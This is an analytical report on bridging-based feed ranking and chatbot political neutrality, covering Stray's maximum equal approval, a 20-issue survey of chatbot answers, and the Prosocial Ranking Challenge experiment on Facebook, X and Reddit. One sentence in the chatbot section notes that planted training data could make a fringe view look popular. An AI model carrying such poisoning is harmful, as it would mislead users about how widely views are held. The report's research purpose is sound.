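The method estimates all four quantities from the ratings, without asking anyone which party they support. The last term accounts for approval that comes from political agreement, and X displays only notes that still score well on quality. If the two parties in the example are at +1 and −1 on the viewpoint scale and are equally generous, post A has a quality of 3.5 and a slant of 1.5, while post B has a quality of 3 and no slant. In this simple form, the method corrects for party size but still ranks A higher, so two reasonable versions of diverse approval can rank the same posts differently.

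The other common signal comes from the content itself. A classifier estimates how much curiosity or compassion a post expresses, regardless of who likes it. This is a case of values engineering, and it can score a new post before anyone has reacted. However, the classifier has to work in the post's language, and Ovadya observes that recommender systems often do the most harm where software handles the local language worst. Diverse approval avoids that problem because it uses only the pattern of reactions, but it may fill a feed with cat pictures, which appeal to both parties without building political trust.

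Both forms differ from simply showing people the other side's posts, which can backfire. But in an experiment Stray described to Hendrix, people subscribed to news sources from the other side for a month, and affective polarization fell by one point. That is about as much as it had been rising every two years in the United States. The effect seems to depend a lot on the tone and circumstances of the contact.

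Bridging also differs from removing toxic posts, which takes away some of the worst content but gives no advantage to a thoughtful post over a dull one. The two measures may need to be combined, since promoting bridging content alone did not significantly reduce polarization in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), the field experiment that Stray led.

### Could bridging silence dissent?

Austin Clyde, then a doctoral student in computer science and a visiting fellow at Harvard, objected to an early version of Ovadya's proposal. In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, Clyde (2022) warns that a system that optimizes hard for bridging could come to treat disagreement as the problem, and might soften some views and silence others. Climate advocates, for example, might have to tone down alarming news to win wider approval, even though societies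 sometimes need positions that look extreme at the time.

Clyde also argues that no metric can capture democratic understanding. In a citizens' assembly, a representative group spends several days discussing an issue with moderators and experts, and its members leave with opinions they have thought through and can endorse. Someone scrolling through a re-ranked feed has done none of this and may not even know why they are seeing a post. An algorithm whose decisions can't be explained may also violate protections for minorities without anyone noticing.

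Stray answers the worry about dissent with conflict transformation, which to him means reducing contempt between opponents while leaving their disagreements in place. Stray and colleagues call the suppression of all conflict "authoritarian pacification", and they accept polarization over issues but not affective polarization. Ovadya and Thorburn likewise reject the idea that bridging should draw everyone toward a common centre.

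Ovadya concedes that heavy-handed bridging-based ranking could hamper activism, but argues that platforms can't avoid shaping public debate, because even a chronological feed rewards whoever posts most. He would let citizens' assemblies decide what a platform's ranking should reward. Ovadya and Thorburn don't expect any formula to capture the whole goal of bridging, and they recommend using several metrics and checking them against that goal.

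These replies show that bridging has a defensible aim, but they offer less support for the signals a ranking system acts on. Under the lower-score rule, a climate warning that scores 5 with one party and 1 with the other would rank below a bland post that scores 2 with both, even if the warning was accurate and courteous. A classifier for compassion or curiosity would rank the courteous warning higher, but it could penalize people who have good reason to be angry. Rewarding diverse approval can also promote prejudice. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a minority, and a post expressing it could then score well with both.

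The damage depends partly on how much weight bridging gets. If bridging is one term among many in a ranking formula, an unpopular argument loses some reach but does not disappear. Clyde's point about deliberation is harder to answer. An assembly would let its own members deliberate about the rules, but everyone else would still only receive the feed.

### Maximum equal approval

A feed can only choose among posts that people have written, whereas a chatbot can write an answer that contains several views. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, adapts diverse approval to chatbots. When someone asks about a controversial topic, the chatbot should give an answer that the same percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. Stray calls this maximum equal approval.

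He arrives at it by rejecting two simpler standards. The first would forbid a chatbot to change anyone's mind, but a model trained to leave voting intentions unchanged would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the facts might persuade someone. The second would allow a chatbot to present only objective facts, but it could still mislead people through its choice of facts. Stray prefers Wikipedia's approach. Its editors try to write articles that all the main parties to a dispute would accept as fair accounts of their views.

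To illustrate, Stray asked a small Llama model several times whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. One answer leaned toward no, another leaned toward yes, and a third listed arguments for each position. He expects that the third would come closest to maximum equal approval, though only a survey of both sides could confirm it. He adds that on such a bitter question, even the best answer might win the approval of only 20% of each side.

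Someone must also decide which sides count. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, and he thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit. A chatbot needn't normally argue for a flat earth, but if the user believes in one, he thinks it should include the best arguments for that belief alongside the stronger case against it. Someone could exploit this flexibility by planting material in a model's training data to make a fringe view look popular.

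### Testing it on 20 issues

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) formally defined and tested the proposal in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Let s₁ and s₂ be an answer's approval from each side. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The maximum equal approval answer is the frontier answer with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. Posts A and B from the earlier example are both on the frontier, and B wins because its gap is 0 while A's is 3. A post that scored 1 with both parties would also have no gap, but it would not be on the frontier because B scores higher with both.

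The researchers chose 20 disputed American policy issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue, they used one standard survey question to divide people into two sides, and adapted ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly "for" to strongly "against". Five chatbots answered every question in their default manner. GPT 5.4 also wrote three more answers to each question: one from each side's perspective and a "balanced" one, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on trade-offs. This produced 1,600 answers.

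The team then recruited 7,434 Americans through an online survey site. Each participant gave their own position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated how much they agreed with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response". The table shows the average rating for that approval statement, where 0 means "strongly disagree", 0.5 is the midpoint and 0.75 means "agree".

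| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Each side's approval of balanced answers was only about 0.06 lower than its approval of answers that took its side. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and the next best kind on 15%. Grok's default answers were almost as even-handed on average, but both sides liked them less, which is why the definition requires high approval as well as equal approval.

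Some topics were more difficult than the averages suggest. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. Liberals' approval was 14% lower in the same comparison on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who object to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote that there were not two sides to consider on school vouchers.

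A score of 0.68 is an average rating slightly short of "agree", not the percentage of people who approve. GPT wrote all the balanced answers, so the study doesn't show whether other models would do as well. Each person read only one answer per issue, so the study provides little evidence about whether partisans would keep using a balanced chatbot if a more agreeable one were available.

### Is neutrality possible?

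In 2025 Fisher, Appel and colleagues published a position paper, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible But Here Is How to Approximate It*. They define neutrality as the absence of bias and argue that no system can achieve it, because people judge bias subjectively and because bias enters through training data, algorithms and users' own behaviour. They recommend approximating neutrality instead.

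Stray and colleagues largely accept this, agreeing that a chatbot can hardly answer a contested question without taking some view. They define neutrality by its purpose, which is to keep the trust of people who disagree. Maximum equal approval is therefore closer to an approximation of the kind Fisher and colleagues call for than to a refutation of their argument. The 2026 study adds evidence that a chatbot can come reasonably close to this standard on many American issues.

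Choosing the sides and weighing them equally still involve value judgments. Critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal groups alike preserves the power of the stronger one. Stray and colleagues reply that equal weight for each side already helps minorities, that favouring one side would drive the other to different sources, and that people often disagree about who holds the power. The first reply works only if the weaker group forms a side of its own. One of the 20 issues is whether transgender athletes may compete in women's sports. Transgender people make up a small fraction of one side, so their approval barely affects the result.

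Approval also doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. The study covers only questions of values, such as whether to tax carbon, not questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. The researchers expect that maximum equal approval would favour accurate answers, because each side would object to misleading arguments from the other, but they have not tested this. If a false belief is common on one side, its holders may also object to an accurate answer, and aiming for equal approval would then reward a chatbot for being vague.

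## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge: a test on three platforms

In 2024 Stray led an experiment that tested whether re-ranking feeds can reduce polarization. It tried five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit during the American presidential election. He and his colleagues published the results in 2026 as *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

### The competition and the five rankings

Stray's team invited anyone to submit a ranking algorithm that might improve a social outcome such as polarization, well-being or knowledge of the news. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, entrants had until April 15, 2024 to submit a working prototype, and up to ten finalists would share $60,000. A panel of academics judged whether each entry rested on a plausible theory and was likely to have a detectable effect. An entry also had to process a feed within half a second and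 keep the feed pleasant enough that participants wouldn't quit.

Three of the five rankings came from the competition. The researchers chose the other two, which use classifiers from Google's Jigsaw. Jigsaw helped pay for those two, and two of its employees co-wrote the paper.

- *Uprank Bridging* sorted posts and comments by the average of six classifier scores, for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
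- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* started from the same average and subtracted penalties for hostile or manipulative language.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the posts in a feed with posts that a language model judged ideologically surprising, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about politics and social issues with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
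- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to topics the user had already been seeing. Half came from moderate outlets and a quarter each from the left and the right, and they made up at most 15% of a user's daily posts.

The formula for the second ranking was

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Here "persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. Suppose a well-argued but furious post scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for persuasion and 0.1 for toxicity, while a milder post scores 0.4 for bridging and zero for the other two. *Uprank Bridging* ranks the furious post first. Penalties for persuasion and toxicity lower the furious post's score to 0.3, so the milder post ranks first instead.

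### How the experiment worked

Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened a feed, the extension sent the text of the first posts, usually up to 50, to the researchers' server, which returned an altered list. Control users' feeds passed through the same server unchanged and with the same delay, so slow loading could not explain any difference between the groups. The extension also recorded what people saw and how long they stayed.

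Recruiting was difficult. The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people, mostly through market research firms, and 17,095 installed the extension. The final sample is the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. About 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and all had reported doing at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. The researchers randomly assigned between 1,300 and 1,450 people to each ranking and about 2,700 to the control group.

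Everyone kept their normal feed for at least two weeks. The two Jigsaw rankings started on September 6, 2024, and the other three in October. Participants answered surveys when they signed up, in the week before the election, and shortly before the inauguration in January. The extension ran until February, but the last survey came only about three to four and a half months after the re-ranking began.

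An election changes how people feel about the parties, and even randomly assigned groups start out slightly different. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the control group's change over time from the treated group's change. Suppose the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party rises from 40 to 41 points in the control group and falls from 40.5 to 40 in a treated group. The estimated effect is then −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 points.

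The paper reports most effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people differ from one another. In this sample, the average gap on the feeling thermometer was 40 points and the standard deviation was 35, so gaps from 5 to 75 points were common. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations on that scale is about one point.

### Less polarization, and a slightly worse experience

Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 49th percentile. The polarization index combines the thermometer gap with questions about how comfortable people are having friends in each party. The thermometer gap alone narrowed by about 1.5 points. The researchers estimate that this gap has grown by 0.6 points a year in the United States over the long run, so the change would undo about two and a half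 years of growth.

Slightly more than half of the estimated fall in the index came from people feeling cooler toward their own party, and the rest from people feeling warmer toward the other. Neither shift is statistically significant by itself, so chance could fairly easily produce one as large. The 1.5-point change also narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, which only the combined index meets. Cooler feelings toward one's own party may be healthy, but bridging is meant to build mutual understanding.

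The researchers found no significant effect on empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, well-being or news knowledge. The well-being estimate is precise enough that a change of more than about 0.04 standard deviations is unlikely, which fits the earlier industry evidence that ranking hardly affects general well-being. The lack of a significant effect on news knowledge is more surprising, because *Add News* was designed to increase that knowledge.

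People's experience of the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. This measure was based on their answers about whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen content that was bad for the world.

Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants averaged only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook in the browser and three on X, so Facebook lost about 7% of its time and X gained about 11%. Stray and his co-authors conclude that bridging need not conflict with a business built on engagement. The figures support that for X, but Facebook would notice a 7% loss, since the fall it reported to investors in 2018 was about 5%. Stray says the team does not know why the platforms differ.

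### The rankings compared

The table gives the results for each ranking. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day. Bold marks results that are significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization | Experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **0.48** | **−0.22** |
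| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **0.36** | −0.14 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | 0.15 | −0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | 0.06 | **−0.51** | 0.01 |

Only *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* significantly reduced polarization, and the second did so without significantly worsening users' experience. But the study was too small to show which ranking works best. The team had planned for about 1,500 people per ranking, enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and the largest effect was less than half that size. The plausible range is −0.077 to −0.011 for *Add News* and −0.046 to 0.024 for *Diverse Approval*, so their true effects could be equal.

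The weak result for *Diverse Approval* is little evidence about the principle, because the ranking used a model's estimates of approval instead of people's actual approval. GPT-4o-mini rated, from 1 to 5, how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post qualified if both scores were at least 3, and the ranking favoured posts whose lower score was high. The researchers did not systematically validate these ratings against real people's opinions. The ranking also drew every user's posts from the same pool, whatever their interests, which may have contributed to the half-minute fall in time on X.

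The headline figures for time probably describe only two of the five rankings. On every platform, the pooled estimate is within 0.001 minutes of the estimate for the two Jigsaw rankings alone. This is likely because the statistical model compares people on the same date who are equally far into their treatment, and the other three rankings started about a month later, when few control users would have matched. A simple average of the five rankings gives a rise of 0.13 minutes on X instead of 0.32. The polarization estimate comes from a different model and matches the average of the five.

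### Weaknesses in the evidence

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 3,739 completed the final survey. People who left in the first two weeks had not yet seen an altered feed, so most of the early losses can't have distorted the comparison. Later losses could have, for instance if the people most annoyed by the other party's posts had quit. But treated and control users were almost equally likely to complete at least one of the two later surveys (about 53%), and the researchers found no sign that treatment changed which kinds of people responded. The results may still not apply to people who would never keep such an extension.

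The number of outcomes is a more serious problem. The team registered ten primary outcomes in advance. If there were no real effects, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The paper reports no correction for this. The strictest common correction would lower the threshold to 0.5%. The polarization result would fail that test, since a result at least as strong would occur by chance roughly 2% of the time, but the decline in users' experience would pass.

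The result is more credible because the researchers named polarization as an outcome and chose to pool the rankings before they saw any data. All five estimates also point in the same direction, but this is weaker support than five independent comparisons would give. All five groups were compared with the same control group, so an unusual change among the control users would have shifted every estimate the same way.

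The effect was also smaller (−0.015) and not significant among people who had not used X in the weeks before treatment. Excluding only people who used X for more than five minutes a week brings it back to −0.027, so the effect does not seem to depend on heavy users of X.

The researchers cite a 1.7-point rise in general social trust as further support. But the survey's scale ran from 0 for "most people can be trusted" to 100 for "you can't be too careful", and they do not mention reversing it. If they didn't reverse it, the higher number means people became less trusting. This result can't count in the rankings' favour until they clarify the coding.

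### Would a platform see larger effects?

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray gives three reasons to expect a larger effect if a company adopted these rankings. The extension could not alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media. People who become less polarized share less polarizing material, which would affect their friends. And journalists and politicians might change what they write if a different kind of post did well.

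The experiment tested none of these. The first is the simplest. Someone who did half their scrolling on a phone received at most half the treatment. If effects grow in proportion to exposure, full coverage would double the effect for that person, but nobody has shown that effects grow this way.

The argument about writers has some outside support. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking what spreads, which gradually changes what is available to read. The experiment could not measure this effect, and neither could Facebook's holdout test, but publishers reportedly turned to outrage after 2018, which suggests that writers do respond. They might respond to a bridging score by becoming more thoughtful, or they might only learn which phrases the classifier labels as compassionate.

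Stray also calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding", but the researchers have better grounds for saying that a platform could keep such a ranking running indefinitely. Their main estimate combines the pre-election and January surveys, so it does not show whether the effect grew or faded. They also did not survey people again after removing the extension, so the study does not show whether the effect lasted without it.

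### How it compares with other experiments

The closest precedent is the re-ranking experiment on X that *Science* published in 2025. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), describes how Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to look for eight kinds of antidemocratic or hostile attitude, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship. They counted a political post as polarizing if it expressed at least four. After three days with normal feeds, they moved such posts down for a week in one experiment and added more of them in another. Each experiment had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

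People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Finding an effect in both directions strengthens the case that the posts themselves were responsible. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes.

Stray's team describes its 1.5 points as similar to this result, but Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 points are a change in the gap between feelings toward the two parties. If the thermometer gap narrowed in the same proportions as the full index, only about 0.7 of the 1.5 points came from warmer feelings toward opponents. Exposure may account for much of the difference. Participants in the earlier study had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, and the researchers had selected people whose feeds contained political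 posts.

The experiments academics ran with Meta during the 2020 election found no such effects. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, and the users' political attitudes did not measurably change over three months. Other teams removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources, and they also found no effect on polarization.

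Stray's explanation is that those experiments tested different changes. A chronological feed can contain as much contempt as a ranked one, and a post from the other side is not necessarily a bridging post. A later study fits this explanation. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) assigned users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made some political opinions more conservative, but it did not change affective polarization. The experiments that did reduce polarization selected posts by their content or by who published them.

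One-off interventions, such as a conversation, a quiz or an advertisement, have larger effects at first than re-ranked feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* cites a 2025 meta-analysis that found an average improvement of 5.4 points on the thermometer, more than three times the effect of re-ranking. The same review raised doubts about how long such gains last and how many people these methods could reach. A platform can apply a new ranking to all its users at once, which is the strongest practical argument for re-ranking despite its small effect.

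### MySky

After the experiment, Stray and several colleagues started GreenEarth, an open-source project based at Berkeley and Georgetown University. It builds recommender systems for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply their own feeds. Many people thought GreenEarth was a feed about climate change, so the team renamed its main feed MySky. By August 28, 2026, the feed had more than 60,000 daily users, according to Stray (2026), in *GreenEarth is now MySky*.

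MySky gives each post two scores. One predicts whether the user will like, share or comment on it, and the other estimates how constructive it is. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that the constructiveness score uses Jigsaw's classifiers. It rewards reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect, and penalizes generalization, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity. The article also says that anger can be constructive, which seems to conflict with the penalty for moral outrage.

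Users can change most of this with sliders. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows settings that draw 30% of candidate posts from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from familiar authors or topics, and 25% from popular posts. Engagement and constructiveness each have a weight of 0.5. A user can turn constructiveness down for a more conventional feed, and a panel explains why each post appeared. If MySky's users resemble those of other platforms, most will never move a slider, so the equal default weights matter more than the range of choices.

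Stray somewhat overstates the evidence when he writes, in AT Protocol's *MySky*, that the Challenge showed bridging feeds "measurably reduce affective polarization". Taken together, the two Jigsaw rankings reduced polarization by 0.029 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Analyzed separately, only the version that penalized toxic posts had a significant effect. MySky's score resembles that version's, but MySky gives half the weight to engagement, chooses from posts across the network and serves people who sought it out, so we can't tell from the experiment how MySky affects its users.

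In the October post *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, Stray (2026) committed the project to open code, open science and, within the limits of privacy, open data. The post gives no results on whether MySky's users have become less polarized or more satisfied, and the August and September announcements gave only the number of users.
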